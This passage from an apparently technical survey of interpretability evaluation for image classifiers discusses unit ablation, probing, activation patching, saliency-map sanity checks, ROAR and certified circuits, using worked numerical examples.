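Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but also measured accuracy on each category separately. One of their networks was an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they removed a unit that responds to beds, overall accuracy went from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points.

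The two sets of results are compatible, because a fall of 23 points in one of 365 categories lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the largest fall in any one category well. That second measure overstates a unit's effect, since the largest of several hundred falls will be above zero by chance alone, and ImageNet has only 50 test images per category, so a single image changes a category's accuracy by 2 points. Chance wouldn't explain a fall of 50 points, or why the damaged categories tend to match what the unit responds to. But Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that the damaged category isn't always the one for which the unit was selective.

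Accuracy on one category is more relevant than overall accuracy to explaining a particular prediction. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used it to test whether groups of units were necessary and whether they were sufficient. The units were in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For "ski resort", the four units whose individual removal reduced accuracy most respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the effect of zeroing larger groups. The first column of results is accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other places, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

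| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across categories. On average, removing a category's top 20 units left accuracy at 53 per cent, while keeping only those 20 lowered the full network's accuracy by 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and tested them on others, so the units weren't chosen for happening to do well on the test images. This is some of the best evidence that a few recognisable units can drive a prediction, but it covers only one layer. The 20 units still received input from every unit in the 12 convolutional layers below, so they are sufficient only in the sense that the network can do without the rest of their layer.

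Leavitt and Morcos object that removing a unit from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn such units. To find out, they trained new networks with a penalty on average selectivity. In a ResNet-20 trained on small photographs, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 per cent. A ResNet-18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet became over 2 per cent more accurate with less selectivity. They also checked that the selectivity hadn't moved from single units to weighted combinations of units.

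This is consistent with the ski resort result, because one network can depend on a bed unit it learned to use in recognising bedrooms, while another spreads the same information over many units and does as well. The dispute over selectivity continued. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites work that removed many units together and found selectivity mildly beneficial, and *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters during the first stages of training. Both findings concern how networks learn in general, so a researcher who wants to explain one trained network still has to test that network.

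### Ten filters out of 17,216

Ghorbani and Zou's Shapley values can also identify units that compensate for one another, which removing one unit at a time would miss. In Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters before its final layer, removing the ten filters with the highest values, by fixing their outputs at their averages, lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent. Removing 20 lowered it to 8 per cent, and removing 30 lowered it to chance level. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

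These filters are necessary, but they explain little about any particular prediction. Many are in early layers and respond to white or black areas, vertical stripes and similar features. Almost everything later in the network depends on these signals. To find filters specific to one category, Ghorbani and Zou recalculated the values using accuracy on that category alone and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For zebras, one of the critical filters responds to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one responds to dumbbell shapes and another to people with visible arms, which agrees with the TCAV result on arms. Removing the top 40 filters for a category greatly reduced the network's ability to recognise it but left overall accuracy intact.

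### A transformer that counts squares

The clearest demonstration that a network can contain decodable information it doesn't use comes from a vision transformer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on an empty background. They made 1,000 synthetic images, 100 for each count from 1 to 10. Each shape is a square that fills exactly one patch or a rectangle that fills three, so the researchers know which patch tokens belong to which object. The network learned to count the shapes perfectly.

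The main example is a pair of images. The network outputs 2 for the image containing a square, A, and a rectangle, B, and 1 for the image containing only A. Six experiments copied activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time.

| What they copied | From | Into | Change in the answer | Layers where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of B | Two objects | One object | 1 to 2 | Early |
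| Empty tokens where B would be | One object | Two objects | 2 to 1 | Early |
| Token of A | Two objects | One object | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| Token of A | One object | Two objects | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| CLS token | Two objects | One object | 1 to 2 | Final |
| CLS token | One object | Two objects | 2 to 1 | Final |

The third and fourth experiments are surprising because A looks the same in both images. By the middle layers, A's token must contain some information about how many other objects are in the image.

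Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to read the count from one object token, one background token or the CLS token of each image. All the probes did badly in the early layers. In the middle layers, the probe on the CLS token exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, but copying that token didn't change the answer until the final layers. Copying object tokens changed the answer in the middle layers, even though probes recovered the count from them poorly there. In the final layers, probe accuracy on object tokens also passed 90 per cent, but copying them no longer had any effect.

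After the last attention layer, no count that a probe finds in an object token can affect the output, because the network computes its answer from the CLS token alone. The middle layers are more informative. Huang and Chang suggest, in what they call a preliminary account, that attention is still writing new information into the CLS token at that stage and soon overwrites whatever the researcher pastes in. If so, the middle-layer count in the CLS token might contribute to the answer in a normal run, and the object tokens could replace it when it is wrong.

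The claim that weakly decodable tokens can have strong effects also needs some care, because the probes were tested on identifying the exact count out of ten, whereas the patching experiments measured the balance between only two answers. A probe would fail on a token that encodes only "more than one", but patching that token would still shift the balance. Consistent with this explanation, when the researchers copied a rectangle's activations from an image with three objects into an image of the rectangle alone, the answer rose from 1 to 2 and never reached 3.

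The study used one trained network and 20 pairs of images that look nothing like photographs. The exact pattern can't carry over to convolutional networks, because they have no CLS token and those that average the last layer's maps use every position. The general point still applies, because one counterexample is enough to show that information a probe reads with over 90 per cent accuracy may have no measurable effect on the output.

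### Removing what a probe finds

Patching a whole token replaces everything in it. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced for language models, tries to remove one property and leave the rest. The program trains a linear probe for the property and subtracts from each activation h the part that lies along the probe's direction w,

h′ = h − (h · w) w,

where w has length 1. It then trains another probe on what remains, removes that direction too, and continues until no linear probe does better than guessing. Finally, the network completes its computation from the altered activations. If its performance barely changes, it didn't need the linearly decodable information about that property. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, summarise the original finding as that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with the property's importance to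 the task.

They also cite later work saying that the removal in such a test must be complete, since the network may otherwise use what is left, and selective, since the output may otherwise change for some other reason. These conditions can conflict, as in the earlier example of two units where the best probe for ink had weights (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves the two units equal.

| Photograph | Before | After removing (1, −1) |
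|---|---|---|
| Dark, with ink | 6, 5 | 5.5, 5.5 |
| Pale, with ink | 3, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Dark, no ink | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Pale, no ink | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

A classifier with its threshold at 2.25 still gets three of the four photographs right, so the removal is incomplete. Removing the only remaining direction would complete it but would also erase darkness. If the diagnosis depended on darkness, the output would change even if the network had never used ink. A real layer has hundreds of directions, so less is lost, and researchers can compare the result with removing the same number of random directions.

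Tiwari and colleagues tested which parts of a probe's direction are used by Gemma-2-9B, a language model. They took a probe that predicts whether the model will answer "True" or "False" and split its direction into sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features twice, by their alignment with the probe and by the sensitivity of the model's answer to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Over five repeats, ablating features that ranked highly in both changed the answer for 10.5 per cent of statements on average, compared with 5.9 per cent for the same number of features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. The first group's larger effect is expected, because those features were chosen partly for their effect on the answer. The features most aligned with the probe had some influence, but the probe's weights were a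 poor guide to which features had the most. This agrees with Haufe and colleagues' warning about interpreting a probe's weights.

### Deleting and restoring pixels

Researchers can test attribution scores in the same way. If the highest-scoring pixels matter most, removing them first should lower the category's probability quickly. Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko proposed two such tests in 2018. For a deletion curve, a program removes pixels from highest score to lowest and plots the probability after each step. For an insertion curve, it starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Good attribution scores give a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

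Suppose a network gives "melanoma" a probability of 0.9. If a program removes pixels in the order ranked by one attribution map, the probability falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 after a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the pixels are gone. If it removes them in a random order, the probability falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The areas under the two curves are about 0.23 and 0.54. A smaller area means the probability fell faster, so the map did better than the random order.

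The main objection is that a photograph with thousands of pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data. The probability may fall because the image has become strange, and a ranking that breaks up edges early could score well without identifying the evidence. Sara Hooker and colleagues' answer, in 2019, was to retrain. Their test, called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

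1. A program computes an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. It replaces a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with an average colour.
3. The researchers train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. They measure its accuracy on the altered test images and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

The new network was trained on images with greyed-out pixels, so a fall in accuracy can no longer be explained by those pixels being unfamiliar. On this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels, though some methods that combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image did much better.

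Retraining creates another problem because it tests a different network from the one the map was meant to explain. Suppose that every melanoma photograph has both ink and a ruler, and that the original network uses only the ink. A faithful map marks the ink, so ROAR removes it. The retrained network learns to use the ruler instead and stays accurate, so the faithful map gets a poor score. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the category the removed pixels held, which may differ from how much the original network relied on them.

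The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map outlines a bird exactly, the grey area is a silhouette of a bird, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. Yao Rong, Tobias Leemann and colleagues identified this leak in 2022 and proposed a correction that needs no retraining. Their method fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes it hard to tell which pixels were removed. Neither this correction nor FunnyBirds' training on incomplete birds solves the problem of redundancy. If either of two strokes of ink is enough for the network to classify an image, deleting only one still doesn't change the classification.

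Scores for hidden units avoid the problem of silhouettes, and researchers can test them by removing units from the highest score down. Ghorbani and Zou compared their Shapley values with conductance, which extends integrated gradients to hidden units. They had to remove about twice as many filters to reduce Inception-v3 to guessing when they ranked the filters by conductance instead of Shapley value. For the category "carousel", removing the top 20 filters lowered accuracy to 8 per cent with Shapley values and 40 per cent with conductance. Shapley values have an advantage in this test because they measure the effect of disabling filters, which is close to what the test measures, whereas conductance was designed to divide a single prediction among units.

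### Switching off a circuit for text

Some of the strongest interventions on circuits use written words as the misleading feature. In the CLIP experiment described earlier, Rajaram and colleagues raised accuracy on mislabelled traffic lights from 3 to 87 per cent by switching off the text circuit. They set its units to zero in every layer they had traced and held all other units in those layers at their values from the normal run. This is a more aggressive version of the edge pruning in the CatFish experiment, which cut only the first set of connections.

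The starting accuracy of 3 per cent makes the result more convincing. Guessing between two colours would give 50 per cent, so CLIP was following the text almost every time. An edit that merely damaged the network would probably have moved accuracy towards 50 per cent. The rise to 87 per cent means that the network still had information about the colour of the light and used it once the text circuit was off. But Rajaram and colleagues call their edits "minimally destructive" without giving CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs afterwards, so it is unclear how much the edits harmed its performance on them. The test set was also small, with 100 images of each type.

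Żukowska and colleagues measured that cost in a larger experiment with Vi-CD. They added words such as "orange" or "espresso" to ImageNet photographs, and traced circuits for 13 words that often fooled OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Instead of switching the circuit off, they steered it. For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its activations with and without the text to get a direction v. They then subtracted part of that direction from the component's output h:

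h′ = h − α · max(0, c) · v, with c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²,

where α sets the strength. If h is (3, 1), v is (1, 0) and α is 1, then c is 3 and the result is (0, 1). If h points away from v, c is negative and the output stays as it was.

| Text on the photograph | Top answer is the written word, before and after | Accuracy with the text, before and after | Accuracy without text, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
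| One large word | 39.1% and 2.8% | 34.7% and 50.0% | 57.0% and 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% and 1.6% | 34.7% and 49.1% | 57.1% and 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% and 3.1% | 34.4% and 45.0% | 57.1% and 49.9% |

The researchers chose the steering strength at which the attack's success fell by about 90 per cent, so the finding is the loss of ordinary accuracy, not that fall. Accuracy dropped by little more than one point for words inside the photograph and by seven points for words around the border. Steering the same number of random connections harmed accuracy about as much but reduced the attack's success less, and less consistently. Steering connections from outside the circuit sometimes made the attack more successful. These controls show that the gain depends on which connections are steered and doesn't come from disturbing the network in general.

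In another test, OpenCLIP had to match harmless photographs with captions, some of which the benchmark's designers had altered by inserting words for weapons. It chose altered captions 11.7 per cent of the time. Steering circuits for revolvers, rifles and assault rifles reduced this to about 5 per cent, while steering random connections as a control reduced it to about 9 per cent. Roughly two fifths of the improvement therefore did not depend on which connections were steered.

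Żukowska and colleagues also merged Vi-CD's class circuits for pairs of categories, and report that the merged circuits could classify images of both categories without further training. They could not have done this if each original circuit favoured its own category whatever the image showed. Related categories also had similar circuits. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared more connections with each other than either did with the circuit for a revolver.

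### Redundancy and unfamiliar activations

Żukowska and colleagues traced the circuit for the same category 20 times, using different photographs each time. The overlap between circuits (IoU) was between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 would score 0.67. The researchers interpret the variation as redundancy in the network, with several overlapping circuits that can perform the same function, as the wheel and window units could in the earlier car classifier. That is plausible, but the overlap also rose steadily as they increased the number of photographs from 8 to 128, so some of the variation is likely to be sampling error that more photographs would remove.

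Ordinary training methods such as dropout can create redundancy. Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step, so the network learns to work without them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could do this by copying information into just enough units to withstand the share dropped in training. In their experiments, small networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the researchers removed a larger share of units than dropout had. A unit in such a network may look unimportant when a researcher removes it alone, even though the network uses it on every image.

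Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance. If a researcher zeroes hundreds of units, later layers receive a combination of values that no photograph would produce, and the output may collapse for that reason alone. When Bau and colleagues kept only 20 of 512 units, the network could still recognise ski resorts, which suggests that the later layers could handle the unfamiliar input. If accuracy had fallen, the result would have been hard to interpret, because the 20 units might have been insufficient or the later layers might have failed on that input.

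Vi-CD's realistic replacement images reduce this problem, but each edited run still mixes activations from two photographs. One component may receive a signal for "striped animal" from the zebra image while another receives a signal for "empty grassland" from its replacement, a combination the network was not trained to handle. Comparing the result with random sets of connections also helps, because they produce the same kind of mixture.

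### Edits that work without an explanation

Ghorbani and Zou made a face classifier more accurate by removing filters, without knowing what those filters did. The classifier, a SqueezeNet that labels faces as male or female, was right for only 54.7 per cent of Black women in a benchmark balanced by gender and skin colour. Ghorbani and Zou calculated each filter's Shapley value for accuracy on this benchmark and removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy rose to 81.9 per cent for Black women and from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent on average. The gain may be smaller on other faces, since they chose the filters using the same benchmark. Even an equal gain on other faces would show only that these filters contributed to the errors, not which facial features they responded to.

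An edit can also block one way of causing an error and leave others available. In the same study, Ghorbani and Zou attacked Inception-v3 with tiny pixel changes designed to make it choose a random wrong category. The attack succeeded almost every time. After they removed the 16 filters that contributed most to its success, it succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, while accuracy on normal images fell from 74 to 67 per cent. But the weakness isn't confined to those 16 filters. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that a new attack designed for the edited network would still work, because it could exploit the filters that remain.

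## Repeating the analysis on random networks, new images and other settings

An explanation of a trained network should change when researchers destroy what the network has learned. It should stay much the same when they change only an incidental choice, such as which 50 photographs of crocodiles to use or which random seed to set. Researchers can check both requirements by repeating the analysis, even if they don't know the correct explanation.

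A map can easily meet either requirement alone without explaining a prediction. A program that fills a map with random noise gives a new result for every network, while an edge detector gives the same map whatever the weights are, because it doesn't use the network.

Retraining the network doesn't count as an incidental choice, because the new network may rely on different features.

### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

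In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random values and compared the new saliency maps with the originals. They started at the logits and worked back towards the pixels one block at a time, which took 17 steps in Inception v3. In a variant, they randomised only one layer.

They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained small networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its attribution maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing how the images relate to their labels.

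The researchers compared pairs of maps mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels have the same order in both maps and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost none | Fail |
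| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost none | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × pixel value | The signs became unrelated, but the map looked similar | Depends on the comparison |

The failure of guided backpropagation is consistent with the proof that it approximately recovers the input image from an untrained network. The last row is simpler to explain, because both methods multiply gradients by the pixel's value or something close to it. Take four pixels with the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 1. With the random gradients 0.4, −0.7, 0.5 and −0.3, the scores are 0, 0, 0.45 and −0.3. With the random gradients −0.2, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.8, they are 0, 0, −0.36 and 0.8. The signs reverse, but both maps mark the same two pixels. In the Inception v3 experiment, the outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map after several blocks had random weights.

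Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can show the outlines in an image. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that has one convolutional filter followed by a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding filter positions are active. That pattern is the same throughout a flat area and changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the gradient map.

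These results are strong evidence against judging a map by eye, because an analyst could mistake an integrated gradients map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a genuine explanation. They are less clear evidence against integrated gradients itself, because its signed scores changed almost as soon as the top layers did.

### Disputes over who fails

A map may also stay the same because of the images used. An image from the standard collection of handwritten digits contains only a digit. A trained network and a random one both respond mainly to that digit, so even a perfect method would produce similar maps for them. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to only part of the image.

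In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, each image paired two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks, but for a random network it highlighted both photographs in a pair. It passed the test as well as the plain gradient did.

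The evidence is a set of example maps, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. It doesn't show that the method explains why a network predicted one category rather than another. The baboon never affected any label in the espresso task, so the network may have stopped extracting baboon features. A map could reflect which features a network extracts and still look the same for every logit. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

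Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, have a different complaint, that the test rewards noise. A common measure of visual similarity, SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical maps score 1. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of zero and score 0.005, which the test would treat as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they may owe part of their good performance to it.

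The choice of measure still affects results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a vision transformer with built-in saliency maps and uses the randomisation test. It finds the original and randomised maps more similar by Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, than by rank correlation.

The order of randomisation matters too. Starting at the logits leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful method should leave the lake out of every map. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a unit whose weights have just been randomised, and one group's activations are five times the other's. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds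 it only about 6 per cent of the time.

Networks with connections that bypass a layer are the clearest example. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the new logits were still strongly correlated with the original ones, because most of the signal went around that layer. Since the network had barely changed, its explanation should have stayed nearly the same. Yet a method that produced a completely different map would have scored better on the test, despite being less faithful.

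They also found that the test and occlusion give different results. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how much the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients. Blurring removes edges, so a map that merely marks edges could do well, which weakens this support for guided backpropagation.

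Binder and colleagues advise using randomisation as a pass-or-fail test and not ranking the methods that pass. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks had been randomised, and a modified version removed much of it. Removing more of the bird isn't necessarily an improvement if the lower layers still respond to it. They also suggest that randomising from the pixels upwards might make a better test, since it would remove the strong activations first.

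Anna Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs in 2023. One averages each method's maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so noisy maps gain less of an advantage. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps.

Guided backpropagation's maps also barely depend on the category, which is evidence against the method apart from this test. Results are fairly consistent for methods that use true gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation. It counted DeepLIFT among these methods. It also reports that the result depends on how the random weights are drawn.

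### Probes and circuits in untrained networks

A probe's accuracy also means little until one compares it with the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. Alain and Bengio's probes improved across the layers of a network with random weights, and Adebayo and colleagues cite other work in which untrained networks provided features useful for classification. If an ink probe gets 97 per cent on the trained melanoma network and 94 per cent on an untrained one, only the three-point difference can reflect what the network learned.

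A probe may also learn the task by itself instead of finding an answer that the network has computed. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks for this problem in 2019, working with language models. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have no meaning, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define

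selectivity = (accuracy on the real task) − (accuracy on the control task).

A probe that scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, the difference between the two scores. Measuring selectivity can change the conclusion about where a network represents something. In ELMo, a language model, probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but substantially more selective on the second.

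Testing a probe on random labels needs adapting for images. Words recur, so a probe can learn a random label for each word, but it can't predict random labels for photographs it hasn't seen. A researcher could instead assign "yes" or "no" at random to each dog breed. A network trained on ImageNet separates breeds well, so a probe might learn this arbitrary grouping and apply it to new photographs. If it did, a successful probe for floppy ears would be weak evidence that the layer represents ears, because the probe could just as well have learned which breeds have floppy ears.

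Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained them on language transformers with random weights. An automated scoring system rated the resulting features about as interpretable as features from trained transformers. The result might not hold for images, but it shows that recognisable features alone are not evidence of what a network learned. This objection applies less to experiments that ablate a feature and measure the change in accuracy, because an untrained network's accuracy is already near chance.

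Researchers usually compare a circuit with random units or connections in the trained network, which tests whether the selection is better than chance. Running the tracing program on an untrained network would show how much of a convincing diagram the program produces even when the network has learned nothing. Cross-Layer Attribution, for example, always returns k units per layer, and each unit will always have some photographs that activate it most.

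### When attribution methods disagree

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, leaving a user with two maps and no obvious way to choose between them. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, who named this the disagreement problem in 2022, found that practitioners often resolve it with ad hoc rules. Picking the method that scores best on a benchmark doesn't resolve it either, because the ranking depends on the test. Guided backpropagation does worse than the gradient under randomisation but better under occlusion.

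Measures of disagreement between maps can mislead. A common one counts how many of the highest-scoring pixels two maps share. If a stroke of ink covers 400 pixels, one map's top 100 pixels might all lie at the left end of the stroke and another's at the right end. The two sets would share no pixels, although both maps highlight the ink.

The same difficulty arises when researchers use one method on slightly different images. Many studies add a little noise to a photograph and count any large change in the map against the attribution method. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the noise may have changed the network's prediction. A faithful map should then change too. In one of their examples, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half the noisy copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85 per cent.

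They therefore count two images as similar only if the predicted category's logit is also nearly the same:

|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ,

where x is the original image, x̃ the altered one and F the logit, while δ and ρ set the permitted differences. The method's instability is then the average distance between its scores on x and on such images, which an image generator produces. This is a fairer comparison, but equal logits don't guarantee equal reasons. If a slight alteration weakened the ink and strengthened the mole's irregular border, the melanoma logit could stay the same while the network relied on different evidence.

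How researchers train the network also affects the stability of its maps. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, start with a model of one layer, f(x) = H(w · x), whose gradient is H′(w · x)w. For two images x and x′, the gradients differ by at most

max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖.

A map is therefore stable if the weights are small and the slope of H changes slowly. The formula requires a smooth H, so it doesn't apply to ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 as its input crosses zero. With ReLU, an arbitrarily small change in the image can switch part of the gradient on.

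Bhusal and colleagues then compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to make the network fail. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training concentrated the gradient on fewer pixels and made the maps more stable under random noise, but accuracy on normal images fell from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent. A score that compares changes in the map with changes in the output also worsened, from 2.33 to 2.55 (lower is better). Adversarial training makes the logits more stable too, so this score can worsen even if the map changes no more than before.

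Bhusal and colleagues added a step that blurs the activation maps in an early layer. This improved the score in all six combinations of dataset and attribution method, though only from 2.55 to 2.54 for gradients on CIFAR-10. The network with ordinary training still had the best score in all six. A researcher can therefore get steadier attribution maps partly by changing the network, but those maps explain the changed network rather than the original.

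### Concept vectors from different random images

A concept vector depends on the random images that serve as its comparison, so two researchers with the same pictures of stripes can get different vectors. The effect is easiest to calculate for vectors based on average activations. With n concept images and N random images, the variance of one unit's entry in the vector is

s_c² / n + s_r² / N,

where s_c² and s_r² are the variances of the unit's activation within the two sets. Julia Wenkmann and Damien Garreau studied the part that comes from the random images in 2025, and found that the variance of concept vectors falls in proportion to 1/N.

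This matters most for TCAV when the concept has a weak effect, since TCAV keeps only the sign of each directional derivative. Suppose that many concept vectors are trained, each with a different random set of 50 images, and that for one zebra photograph the derivative averages 0.1 across them, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the values are normally distributed, about 31 per cent of the vectors give the wrong sign. With 800 random images per set, the standard deviation falls to 0.05, and about 2 per cent of the vectors give the wrong sign.

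Kim and colleagues' t-test doesn't remove this variation, because a concept can pass the test even if its individual vectors differ. Using more random images is an easy way to reduce the variation, because nobody has to label them. But it doesn't reduce the first term, which comes from the choice of concept images.

### Voting on the units of a circuit

Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits also vary when the photographs in the concept dataset are changed. Anani and colleagues cite 2025 work in which circuits in language models changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) report in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* that retraining a network can also alter its apparent circuit while preserving its function.

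*Certified Circuits* tries to remove the units whose selection depends on a few particular photographs. The main experiments use ResNet-101 and choose from 3,840 channels at the ends of its four main stages. For each of 100 ImageNet categories, the program starts with 50 photographs and proceeds as follows:

1. It deletes each photograph with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20.
2. It scores the channels on the remaining photographs, by default with a gradient-based relevance score, and selects a fixed share of the highest-scoring channels in each layer.
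3. It repeats these steps 1,000 times with new deletions and counts how often it selected each unit.
4. It certifies a unit as part of the circuit if a statistical test supports a selection rate above 0.95, and certifies it as outside the circuit if the rate of rejection is above 0.95. Otherwise it abstains, which also leaves the unit out.

Because the program can reuse each photograph's scores, 1,000 rounds take 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for an ordinary circuit.

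The method gives each decision a radius, the number of photographs that someone could add, remove or replace without reversing it. Suppose someone adds one photograph. The program deletes the newcomer in 60 per cent of rounds, and those rounds give the same votes as before. A unit's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 0.4, so a unit that had more than 0.95 still has a majority. With two new photographs, the program deletes both in only 36 per cent of rounds, and the share could fall to 0.31. In general, the radius is

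r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

where τ is the voting threshold, p is the probability of deletion, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 0.95 and 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the radius is 1.

Anani and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they say that the certified circuit remains unchanged within this radius. For example, the program might select a unit in every round except those that include one odd photograph. Without that photograph, the unit's share is 1. With the photograph added, the program selects the unit only in rounds that delete the photograph, so its share is 0.6. That is still a majority, but it is below 0.95, so a second run would abstain and drop the unit. Their proof shows that a decision can't reverse between "in" and "out", but not that a second run returns the same circuit.

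One photograph in 50 is also a small change. A deletion probability of 0.99 raises the radius to 59 but leaves an average of half a photograph per round, so the method needs a larger concept dataset. It worked well at that radius with 1,000 photographs per category.

The experiments are better evidence of stability than the guarantee is. When Anani and colleagues retraced circuits on different collections of photographs, certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary circuits did. They also report an average overlap of 0.973 between runs with different random seeds. Those runs used the same photographs, so this figure shows only that 1,000 rounds are enough to average out the random deletions.

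### High accuracy on a circuit's own category

To test a circuit, Anani and colleagues set every channel outside it to zero and measure how often the network still gives the right category. They report the best accuracy over all circuit sizes. They build the ordinary circuits by running the same selection once on all 50 photographs.

| Photographs | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits | Share of channels, ordinary and certified |
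|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% and 34% |
| ImageNet-A, chosen because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% and 34% |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% and 27% |
| ImageNet-C, slightly blurred | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% and 42% |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside ImageNet's categories | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% and 42% |

On ImageNet, certified circuits are about half the size of ordinary ones and 12 points more accurate. Anani and colleagues take the results to mean that certified circuits capture the concept better and generalise to unfamiliar photographs. But they test each circuit only on photographs assigned to its own category, so a bias towards that category would raise its score.

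Removing channels can easily create such a bias. The table shows invented logits for a network and for a crocodile circuit that has lost most of the units for lizards.

| Photograph | Full network, crocodile and lizard | Circuit, crocodile and lizard |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden crocodile | 4 and 5 | 4 and 1 |
| Lizard | 2 and 6 | 2 and 1 |

The circuit corrects the network's mistake on the crocodile and makes a new one on the lizard, but only the correction would count in the test. This is consistent with Anani and colleagues' explanation that accuracy falls in large circuits because they include competing features and become less specific to the category.

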